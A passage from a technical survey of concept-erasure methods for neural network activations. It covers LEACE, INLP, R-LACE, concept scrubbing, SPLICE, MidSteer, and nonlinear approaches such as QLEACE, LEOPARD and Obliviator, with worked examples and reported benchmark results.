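Here μ is the mean activation and W is a whitening matrix, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Q projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where w is the Fisher discriminant. The best linear probe determines how far each activation moves, and the difference in means determines the direction.

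This is the smallest edit because the Fisher score is the only part of the activation that must be removed. Any linear score u·h that has the same average in both classes satisfies u·δ = 0. Its covariance with the Fisher score is u·Σ_h·w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all activations pooled together, and this is zero because Σ_h·w is a multiple of δ. The smallest edit therefore regresses each coordinate on the Fisher score and keeps the residual. This minimises the error in each coordinate separately, so the same edit remains the best if some coordinates count more than others. *LEACE* proves this for every squared distance that comes from an inner product.

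In the earlier example, δ = (1, 0), and within each class the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9. The simplest erasing edit, mean projection, deletes the direction δ by setting the first coordinate to its mean. If the classes are equally common, this moves points by an average squared distance of 1.25. The Fisher direction is (1, −0.9), so LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which reduces the average squared distance to 0.44. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the prediction does too, and it can't help a linear detector.

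### Erasing with the label

An edit can be smaller still if it uses each example's label. EleutherAI calls this version Oracle LEACE. It regresses the activations on the labels and keeps the residuals. With two classes, it subtracts (1 − π)δ from every activation with the concept and adds πδ to every activation without it. If the classes are equally common, each class moves halfway towards the other. In the example, this reduces the average squared distance to 0.25.

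Using the label in the edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear detector to find. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0 or 1. It is 1 for 75% of examples with the concept and 25% of those without it, so the best possible detector is right 75% of the time. The class means differ by 0.5, so the edit subtracts 0.25 from examples with the concept and adds 0.25 to those without it. Examples with the concept are then at −0.25 or 0.75, and examples without it are at 0.25 or 1.25. Both classes now have a mean of 0.5, but they share no values, so a nonlinear detector can recover every label.

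In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited with the label-using version of LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, because its output depends only on the activation. EleutherAI recommends the label-using version only for models with frozen weights, because these can't adapt to the traces it leaves.

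### INLP and R-LACE

Before LEACE, a common method was iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A researcher trains a linear classifier, projects out its weight vector, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until the classifiers can no longer predict the concept. INLP removes the classifier's weight direction, but equalising the class means requires removing the direction of the difference between them. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out (1, −0.9) leaves the class means 0.67 apart. A second round then deletes the only remaining dimension, although removing one direction would have been enough.

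*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) proves that, for the same reason, INLP can remove too many directions in linear regression. Its replacement, R-LACE, alternates between adjusting a linear predictor to lower its loss and adjusting a projection of fixed rank to raise it. The paper tests both methods on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. Before erasure, a linear classifier could predict gender from the encodings with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the majority class (53.5%), while one round of INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP reached 53.2% after 100 rounds, but accuracy at predicting profession had dropped from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after removing one direction with R-LACE.

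LEACE has since replaced both for most purposes. It needs no gradient-based training. In a similar test, it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE and was the only one of the three methods to reach chance accuracy with a small edit.

The choice of erasure method can change what researchers conclude about a model. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a property and check whether the model gets worse at its task. *LEACE* repeated such an experiment on parts of speech in BERT, erasing them at one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still hadn't fully erased the property, whereas LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, which would suggest that the model depends on parts of speech there, but LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds random projections as a control. In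 two of three cases, they hurt the main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP was poor evidence that the model needed the erased property. Random projections never hurt the main task more than mean projection or LEACE did.

### One layer later

In the four clusters of the XOR problem, the class means already agree, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But consider the function

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

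It equals 2 on both clusters with the concept and −2 on both without it. A feed-forward block can compute it with four ReLU units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The block then adds the result to the residual stream, where a linear detector can read it perfectly.

A later block can also restore something that LEACE really did remove, such as the third coordinate that stored x₁·x₂ in the earlier example.

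Trained models encode concepts in nonlinear forms. After R-LACE reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender from a set of word vectors to near chance, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found that a kernel classifier and a small neural network still predicted it with over 90% accuracy. QLEACE and kernel erasure methods are designed to stop nonlinear classifiers like these from detecting a concept.

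*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether later layers recover an erased property. It used INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer, then trained new probes on all the layers after it. In one condition, when the edit was at one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. Recovery was sometimes weaker, and one edit at the second layer left the later probes at 33–42% accuracy.

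### Scrubbing every layer

*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. If one block restores the concept in linear form, the next edit removes it again.

An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so fitting every edit on the unedited model and then applying them all at once may leave some of the concept behind. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the edits one layer at a time. It fits and applies the first layer's edit, runs the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next edit on the result.

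The main experiment removed part-of-speech information from seven language models. An automatic tagger labelled about four million tokens for fitting, and another four million were used for testing. Each edit acted on the input of a transformer block, just after normalisation. The table shows the average number of bits each model needed to predict one byte of text (lower is better). SAL is an orthogonal projection that also equalises the class means, and for two classes it is the same as mean projection. The random projections removed as many dimensions as the erasing ones. The last column is a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

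| Model | No edit | Random projection | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

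Random projections had almost no effect, so the models do seem to depend on linearly encoded parts of speech, though how much is less clear. LEACE and SAL give the same guarantee, yet SAL did far more damage, which suggests that it also removed other useful information. LEACE may have done so too. It made three of the four Pythia models worse than the baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to use frequencies, so some of the damage probably comes from pushing the activations into regions they never occupied in training.

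LEACE also caused a numerical problem at certain layers of some models, where the length of the activations grew without limit. This can happen because LEACE isn't generally an orthogonal projection and can make activations longer. The fix was to mix the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix just enough to stop the total variance from growing. This preserves the guarantee, since a weighted average of two matrices that send δ to zero also sends it to zero.

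Scrubbing doesn't solve the four-cluster problem. At every layer the class means are equal, so the edit leaves x₁ and x₂ unchanged, and the next block can compute the concept from them and use it. Scrubbing at the following layer removes the result but leaves x₁ and x₂ in the residual stream.

### Leaks through a classifier's decisions

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) shows that the last step of a network can bring back a concept after linear erasure. That step is linear except for the conversion of scores into probabilities or decisions, and this conversion alone can be enough.

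V-information measures how much a class of detectors V can extract about a concept from an activation. It is the lowest expected cross-entropy of a constant guess minus the lowest that any detector in V achieves from the activation. A representation is guarded when its V-information about the concept is below a small number ε. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information, so by the data-processing inequality no computation on the activation can increase the information about the concept.

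This inequality can fail for smaller classes. Suppose t processes the activation h, and g predicts the concept from the result. Together they form one detector, g(t(h)), that works directly on the activation. If V contains every function, it contains g(t(h)), so processing doesn't improve prediction. But if V contains only linear detectors and t isn't linear, g(t(h)) is usually not in V, so a linear detector may predict the concept better from t(h) than from h.

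Ravfogel and colleagues first consider a downstream linear classifier with two answers, such as whether a review is positive. They prove that if the activations are guarded, the classifier's answers are too. The theorem depends on an unusual class of detectors, which threshold a linear score and can output only two probabilities, p and 1 − p. Applying such a detector to the classifier's answers is equivalent to applying a single detector from the same class to the activation.

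Ordinary logistic detectors don't have this property, as the four clusters show. A classifier that outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 does so only on the cluster at (1,1). The concept is certainly present when the output is yes, and has a probability of one third when the output is no. The outputs contain 0.31 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 1, although logistic detectors can extract none from the activations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because thresholded detectors classify 75% of these examples correctly, so the clusters aren't guarded against them.

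A second result applies when the concept is present in half of the examples and no linear classifier predicts it with more than 50% + ε accuracy. The share of examples that any linear classifier labels yes then differs between the two classes by at most 2ε. In the four clusters, ε is 25 percentage points, and the classifier above labels 50% of one class yes and none of the other, so the difference equals the limit. LEACE doesn't guarantee that ε is small, so anyone who wants decisions to be independent of a concept should also check how accurately a linear classifier can predict it.

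With more than two answers, a softmax classifier can leak the concept completely. It computes one linear score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. For the four clusters, the four answers can have the weight vectors α(1,1), α(−1,1), α(−1,−1) and α(1,−1). At the point (1,1), the scores are then 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the first answer gets a probability of 99.5%. The answer identifies the cluster, so a second linear classifier that receives the four answers as separate inputs can recover the concept without error. Ravfogel and colleagues extend this construction to any data that hyperplanes divide into regions with a single label each. This matters for language models because their last step is a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and earlier work had assumed that this softmax couldn't recover a linearly erased concept.

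Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on BERT's encodings of biographies, using R-LACE to remove gender. New linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish between two professions, for 15 such pairs, leaked very little about gender. Classifiers trained to leak it revealed somewhat more, which shows that the erasure didn't carry over perfectly to new data. When the researchers trained softmax classifiers with more possible answers to leak gender, 4 to 8 answers were enough to recover it almost completely. Those answers were arbitrary labels chosen for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that a normal profession classifier would leak as much.

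After linear erasure, ordinary classifiers can still treat the classes differently. *LEACE* measured the gap between men and women in the same profession in how often a classifier identified that profession correctly. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations of men and women overall, while the averages may still differ within a single profession.

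### Which erasing projection to use

LEACE and mean projection both send δ to zero but otherwise treat the activations differently. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation on the edited activations makes the same predictions with either projection, provided the loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited activations, and refitting the weights cancels this map.

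In the two-dimensional example, with all means set to zero, mean projection turns an activation into (0, h₂) and LEACE turns it into (0.9h₂, h₂). Every linear score on either is a multiple of h₂, so a refitted classifier can produce the same scores after either edit. Regularisation can still lead to different classifiers because it penalises large weights, and the shortest weight vector that produces the score h₂ has length 1 after mean projection but only 0.74 after LEACE. The difference can be even larger for a classifier that isn't refitted. The fixed readout h₁ − 0.9h₂ becomes constant after LEACE, but equals −0.9h₂ after mean projection. The later layers of a language model are usually fixed too, which helps to explain why LEACE and SAL had such different effects in concept scrubbing.

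Holstege and colleagues use this freedom to protect a task. Their method, SPLICE, erases one concept without changing the covariance between the activations and a second label. Among the projections that do both, it picks the one that moves the activations least. It can't work if the two concepts have the same difference-in-means direction, because it would have to delete and keep the same vector. Later papers, such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), call the method SPLINCE.

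One test applied SAL, LEACE and SPLICE to the last layer of three Llama models, aiming to remove gender stereotypes but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B before erasure, each extra point on a stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and each extra point on a factual scale multiplied them by 15.71. A factor of 1 would mean no influence. All three methods reduced the stereotype factor to between 0.79 and 0.88 in every model. The factual factor in Llama 2 7B fell to 5.90 with SAL and 12.14 with LEACE, but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 3.50 with SAL, 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLICE. SPLICE kept the most factual information in every model, but preserving a covariance exactly did not preserve the model's behaviour exactly. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where keeping the covariance can distort the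 activations a lot.

### Steering as a form of erasure

Some steering methods remove a behaviour by deleting each activation's component along the difference in means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is the same edit as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. The edits match because, under these conditions, the Fisher discriminant in the two-class LEACE formula points along the difference in means, so one vector can both measure the concept and remove it.

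Real activations don't satisfy this assumption, but the edit still equalises the class means, because deleting s always makes δ zero. The assumption is needed only to show that this is the smallest edit that equalises them. The result doesn't extend to ordinary steering vectors, because they shift both classes equally and so erase nothing.

Gaintseva and colleagues then switch concepts instead of deleting them. Subtracting twice the component along s reflects each activation, which reverses the difference in means. Their LEACE-Switch method doubles the correction in the LEACE formula, which also reverses the difference in means but changes the activations less. Both edits work in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

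Their own method, MidSteer, avoids this. It finds the smallest affine edit that makes the activations' covariance with the source concept equal to their original covariance with the target concept. In effect, it measures the source concept with a linear probe, then subtracts the source's covariance vector and adds the target's, both in proportion to that measurement. If the target's covariance vector is zero, MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

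In an image generator, the simple reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, MidSteer scored 70.7 on how well the picture matched the word "motorcycle", the same as the unedited model, while the simple reflection scored 52.9 and LEACE-Switch scored 53.3.

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without changing the helpfulness score. LEACE-Switch lowered toxicity to 0.344 at best. The strongest version of the simple method raised toxicity slightly to 0.380 and badly damaged the model's handling of unrelated concepts. MidSteer's best result came from multiplying its correction by 5, but the edit meets the theorem's covariance condition only when the multiplier is 1.

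## Can a concept be erased against nonlinear detectors?

In principle, a concept can be erased against nonlinear detectors. If the edited activations have the same distribution with and without the concept, no detector can do better than a constant guess. Several recent methods aim for this, and the best bring strong nonlinear detectors close to chance. But none comes with a proof that training makes the distributions equal, and a statistical test can still find traces of the concept where the detectors fail.

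### Equal averages of more features

The equal-means condition for linear erasure extends to detectors that use a weighted sum of any features computed from the activation, such as its coordinates and all products of two coordinates. If every feature has the same average in both classes, no such detector beats a constant guess, for the same reason as in the linear case. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves this for polynomial detectors of any degree, along with a converse that covers cross-entropy. For quadratic detectors, the condition is that both classes have the same mean and covariance.

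In the four clusters of the XOR problem, the means are equal but the covariances aren't: x₁ and x₂ have covariance +1 with the concept and −1 without it. To see what happens when an edit equalises them, give each cluster some Gaussian scatter, with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The clusters with the concept now lie at a = ±√2 and b = 0, with an overall standard deviation of 1.5 along a and 0.5 along b. For the clusters without the concept, a and b are swapped. The smallest edit, in average squared distance, that equalises the covariances makes all four standard deviations equal to 1. It multiplies a by 2/3 and b by 2 for examples with the concept, and a by 2 and b by 2/3 for the others.

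No quadratic detector can now beat a constant guess. But examples with the concept still form two lumps along a and a bell curve along b, while examples without it form a bell curve along a and two lumps along b. The fourth power of the coordinate averages 1.4 along the direction with two lumps and 3 along the one with the bell curve, so the score b⁴ − a⁴ averages about +1.6 with the concept and −1.6 without it.

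### Edits that depend on the label

The edit in this example requires knowing the class of each activation. Quirke and Belrose derive a general method of this kind, QLEACE. It applies a separate affine map to each class so that all classes end up with the same mean and covariance, chosen to minimize the average squared distance between the original and edited activations. *Representation Surgery* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses similar affine maps for steering, matching either the means alone or the means and covariances.

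A single linear map for both classes would usually destroy much more. It equalises the covariances only if their difference is zero along every direction the map keeps. If the difference has full rank, the space splits into two subspaces, and the difference is positive along every direction in one and negative along every direction in the other. A map that equalises the covariances can't keep any direction in either subspace, so it keeps at most half of the dimensions.

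An erasure method that uses the label avoids this loss but can leave traces of the concept in the data, as the label-using version of LEACE did. Quirke and Belrose picture the data as filling a box. Applying a separate map to each class slants the box differently for each, and a powerful enough network can learn to tell the resulting shapes apart.

Quirke and Belrose tested QLEACE by training image classifiers on images edited with it. Simple feedforward networks always learned more slowly after the edit. Convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 dataset sometimes reached a lower loss than on the original images, because they had learned to use information about the label that the edit added. The researchers call this backfiring. Their label-free variant applies LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction along which some class's covariance differs most from the average. This variant can't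 add information about the label, but it leaves some of the quadratic information in place. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned faster with it than with LEACE alone.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* applied several affine edits to the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B and trained new probes to tell whether the prompt had been toxic. Accuracy was 86.8% without an edit. Mean matching raised it to 99.2%, probably because the edit treated toxic and non-toxic prompts differently. Matching covariances as well reduced accuracy to 71.3%, but an attacker who knew the edit could invert it and bring accuracy back up to 84.9%.

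### Why kernel erasure protects only against its own kernel

Another approach is to erase the concept linearly in a much larger set of features. A kernel k(h, h′) measures how similar two activations are and equals the dot product of their feature vectors. Linear erasure needs only these dot products, so it can work without computing the features themselves, even if there are infinitely many. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−|h − h′|²/2σ²), where the width σ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar.

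*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) first applies R-LACE to the kernel's features, training a projection against a linear classifier to find a direction to delete. It then trains a small neural network to map each activation to a new one whose features are as close as possible to the projected ones.

With a Gaussian kernel, this last step can't be exact. Every activation has similarity 1 with itself, so its feature vector has length 1. Deleting a direction shortens any vector that has a component along it, and no activation has a feature vector shorter than 1. The erasure therefore carries over to the new activations only approximately.

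The main experiment erased gender from word vectors. Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel were over 99% accurate. When the classifier used the same kernel and settings as the edit, average accuracy fell to 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. But a polynomial classifier with different settings was still 98% accurate, and a neural network with one hidden layer was 97% accurate whichever kernel the edit had used. Combining several kernels in the edit didn't help. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that a different kernel, or the same kernel with different settings, computes different features, which may still separate the classes.

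The Gaussian kernel nevertheless provides a better target for the edit. Two distributions with the same average features under this kernel must be identical. The distance between their average features is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the MMD between the classes is zero after the edit, no detector can find the concept. A method can therefore minimise the MMD between the classes' edited activations directly, instead of projecting the features and then looking for activations that match them.

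### A linear edit can defeat nonlinear detectors

A linear edit can erase a concept completely. But if an edit applies the same function to every activation, that function can't be invertible if the erasure is to be complete, because a detector could undo the edit and then work as before. In the four clusters without scatter, deleting x₂ erases the concept. The remaining coordinate, x₁, is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both classes, so it contains no information about the concept.

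*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that searches for projections of this kind. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. Gradient descent then adjusts that many vectors to minimise the MMD between the classes after projection, with a penalty that keeps the vectors perpendicular and of length 1. Detectors are used only after training, to test the result. A version that starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE worked better, because training on the MMD alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

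In one test, LEOPARD erased gender from BERT's 768-dimensional encodings of biographies. Before the edit, a small neural network could predict gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. With 150 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 55.9%, close to the chance level of 53.5%, and profession accuracy was 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both were 54.1%. Of two earlier nonlinear editing methods, FaRM left gender accuracy at 58.8% and profession accuracy at only 55.6%, and KRaM left them at 56.4% and 51.4%.

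A linear edit can also be too restrictive. One experiment tried to erase the "race" label from a set of tweets, where it stands for the tweet's dialect, while keeping sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions did worse on both, with 57.2% for race and 70.2% for sentiment. Even in the better biography result, LEOPARD deleted 618 dimensions, whereas LEACE deletes one for a two-class concept.

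### Measuring dependence

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a nonlinear edit and measures leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

Two variables are independent if no function of one has a nonzero covariance with any function of the other. Suppose we first allow only linear functions with weight vectors of length 1. The largest covariance we can get is then the largest singular value of the table of covariances between the coordinates of the two variables. The sum of all the squared singular values is zero only if there is no linear correlation at all. HSIC is the same sum for functions built from kernels. A limit on the size of these functions keeps them smooth, so that they can't simply memorise the sample. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent.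 The estimate from n examples is

trace(KHLH)/n²

where K holds the similarities between activations, L holds the similarities between labels, and H subtracts averages.

If the concept has two classes, HSIC is a constant times the squared MMD between them, so Obliviator and LEOPARD have the same kind of objective but use different edits.

But only a value of exactly zero guarantees erasure. In the four clusters without scatter, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is

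(1 − exp(−2/σ²))²

This is 0.75 for σ = 1 but 0.0004 for σ = 10, because a wide kernel is nearly insensitive to the difference between the clusters. A quadratic detector is perfect in both cases.

### How Obliviator works

Obliviator alternates between two steps.

1. A network with one hidden layer transforms the activations. Its training lowers the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept. At the same time, it raises the HSIC between its output and the original activations, the input to this round and, if available, the labels of a task that should survive the edit.
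2. An eigenvalue problem finds smooth functions of the network's output that covary as strongly as possible with the information to be kept, but not at all with the unwanted concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

HSIC adds up all forms of dependence into one number, so a network trained to reduce one HSIC while raising others tends to lose useful information that contributes little to the sum. The second step counters this by making that information more prominent before the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same loss but without the repeated rounds, erasure stalled before it was complete, whether the network had one hidden layer or four.

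The researchers tested the edited activations with ten detectors and reported the accuracy of the best one. Seven were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and different settings, and three were neural networks with two hidden layers, trained from different random starts. Both types were needed, because after erasure with the single four-layer network, the neural detectors were at chance while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. When the researchers used the second step to reduce the number of dimensions, the neural detectors became about as accurate as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had been there before but the neural detectors had failed to learn it.

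The full method brought the attackers close to chance on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. With BERT fine-tuned on each task, the best earlier method left them 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. By the end of the erasure on the biographies, a larger network with five hidden layers could barely fit its training examples, which is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new examples alone. However, Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

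### Erasing by reconstruction

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also uses HSIC to remove the concept, but it preserves everything else by reconstructing the activation. An encoder turns the activation h into a code z of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives z and the concept label c and tries to rebuild h. The training loss is

average of |h − d(z, c)|² + λ·HSIC(z, c)

The decoder has the label, so the encoder can leave the concept out without making reconstruction harder, and the first term rewards it for keeping everything else. In the four clusters without scatter, z = x₁ is a perfect code because it is independent of the concept and the decoder can use it with the label to recover x₂, which equals x₁ with the concept and −x₁ without it.

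The paper proves that if reconstruction is exact and z is independent of c, then z contains as much information about h as any function of h that is independent of the concept. The proof is for activations with discrete values. Let H stand for entropy and I for mutual information. The activation determines z, so learning c as well adds nothing about z, and the chain rule for information gives

I(h; z) = I(c; z) + I(h; z | c) = 0 + H(h | c) − H(h | z, c)

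The last term can't be negative, and exact reconstruction makes it zero, which gives the largest possible value.

The theorem therefore assumes that the concept has been erased, since independence already means that no detector can find it. It then proves that if reconstruction is exact, the code has lost as little other information as possible. A further result limits how much other information is lost when reconstruction is imperfect, but it doesn't limit leakage. In practice, training only reduces an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, and according to the paper, it may not reach the ideal conditions.

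The theory also assumes that the activation is a one-to-one function of the concept and some remaining content, and that the concept and this content are independent. Without this assumption, exact reconstruction can be incompatible with a code that is independent of the concept. Suppose the activation has two equally likely values when the concept is present and three when it is absent. For exact reconstruction, the code must also have two equally likely values when the concept is present and three when it is absent, so it can't be independent of the concept.

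The table compares the autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies at about the same gender accuracy, for which the chance level is 53.7%. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained without and with profession labels, which the autoencoder never uses. Each method's results come from the best of five training runs.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
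|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Akbari and colleagues reported only a mild loss of profession accuracy for DeepSeek when Obliviator used profession labels. In this comparison, profession accuracy after Obliviator is at most 70%, well below the 85% that a classifier reaches on the unedited activations.

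The later layers of a language model take activations as input, so the code z must be decoded before it can go back into the model. One solution is to decode every code with the same label, such as "non-toxic". If z is independent of the concept, the decoded activation is too. But when the researchers did this at every step of text generation in Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction errors raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, from 3.4 to 2,807. Using a code of 2,048 numbers and training on more token positions reduced it to 10.9.

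The version that worked best keeps the original activation and adds the difference between two reconstructions, one with the label "non-toxic" and one with "toxic". It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.8. But the edited activation still contains whatever the reconstruction missed, which may include information about the concept, so the erasure guarantee no longer applies.

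### What failed detectors can show

A detector that succeeds proves that the concept is still there, but a failure may only mean that the detector had too little data or the wrong form. The same paper tried to recover the concept from its codes with a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On one set of tweets, where chance was 50.1%, their accuracies were 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%, so testing with only the neural network would have underestimated the leakage.

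On the other set, all three were within one percentage point of the chance level of 63.1%. The paper then tested directly whether the code was independent of the concept. It computed HSIC on new examples, shuffled the concept labels 500 times, and checked whether the real labels gave an unusually high value. If the code were independent of the concept, about one test in 20 would reject independence by accident. With 1,000 examples, none of 20 tests did. With 5,000 examples, ten did, and on the first set of tweets 13 did. Some dependence therefore remained, but it was weak, since HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 on both sets.

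Accuracy can also hide leakage when one class is more common. Suppose 37% of examples have the concept, and the edited activations divide the examples into two equal groups. The concept is present in 47% of the first group and 27% of the second. The most accurate guess is "absent" in both groups, so no detector can exceed the chance accuracy of 63%. Yet a detector that ranks the first group above the second has an AUROC of 0.61.

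### What perfect erasure has to cost

If the unwanted concept is correlated with something useful, even a perfect erasure method must lose some of the useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating such a trade-off. For example, suppose half of the tweets in a dataset are happy and half are sad, and that 80% of the happy ones but only 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English, with the rest in Standard American English. After perfect erasure of dialect, a sentiment detector must label the same fraction q of tweets happy in both dialects. The true fractions are 80% in African-American English and 20% in Standard American English, so the detector's error rates are at least |q − 0.8| and |q − 0.2|. These add up to at least 0.6, and the dialects are equally common, so the detector is wrong at least 30% of the time.

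Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation. When each sentiment had equal numbers of tweets in both dialects, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. With the 80% mix, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* used synthetic data to see which information erasure removes. The concept depended on one of three content variables, and the strength of that dependence could be adjusted. At every strength, a neural detector performed at chance after the edit. The two unrelated variables stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. In the toxicity experiment, a prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an edit that keeps the topic fully recoverable can't push the best toxicity detector below that accuracy.

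Some of the task performance lost to erasure is due to how a model arranges information, and changing that arrangement can reduce the loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* first transforms the activations so that the unwanted concept and the task share less information, then applies existing erasure methods. At similar levels of leakage, this raised the accuracy of the worst-performing group by an average of 21.9 percentage points.

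## What can a fixed added vector do to a nonlinearly encoded concept?

Adding a fixed vector to the activations can change the score that a fixed nonlinear detector gives, but a refitted detector can still find the concept. The same vector may raise the fixed detector's score for some activations and lower it for others. A large enough vector can sometimes raise the score for all of them, but it may move the activations to values that the network never produces on its own.

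### A refitted detector can undo the addition

Suppose a detector f works on the original activations, and an edit replaces every activation h with h + αv. The detector g(h) = f(h − αv) then gives each edited activation the score that f gave the original. If g belongs to the same class as f, the best detector in the class has the same loss, accuracy and AUROC as before the edit.

This works for any class closed under translation, meaning that shifting the input of a detector in the class always gives another detector in the class. Linear detectors with a bias, polynomials up to a given degree and MLPs with biases all qualify. A class containing only the product x₁·x₂ does not qualify, because after a shift of 1 along the first coordinate the score must become (x₁ − 1)·x₂ = x₁·x₂ − x₂, so the class must also allow linear terms.

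The argument requires adding the same vector to every activation. If a system adds the vector only to activations that a detector flags, it may map two different activations to the same point, and then nothing can tell them apart.

### When a rise in the score is certain

The later layers of a network don't adapt to an edit, so the effect on a fixed function matters too. Let f be a smooth score and let v have length 1. Taylor's theorem gives

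f(h + αv) − f(h) = α ∇f(h)·v + (α²/2) vᵀHv

The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the score rises along each coordinate, so ∇f(h)·v is the slope of the score in the direction v. H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between h and h + αv, and vᵀHv measures how fast the slope changes along v. Write g for the slope at h, and suppose that vᵀHv never falls below −L along the path. Then

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≥ αg − α²L/2

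If g is positive, the score rises for every strength α between 0 and 2g/L. The guaranteed rise is largest at α = g/L, where it equals g²/(2L). At higher strengths the score may still rise, but the bound no longer guarantees it once α reaches 2g/L. A linear detector has L = 0 and the same slope everywhere, so a vector that raises one score raises all of them at any strength. For a nonlinear detector, the bound guarantees a rise across a whole dataset only if the slope is positive at every activation, and the smallest slope then limits the strength.

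### Pushing the four clusters

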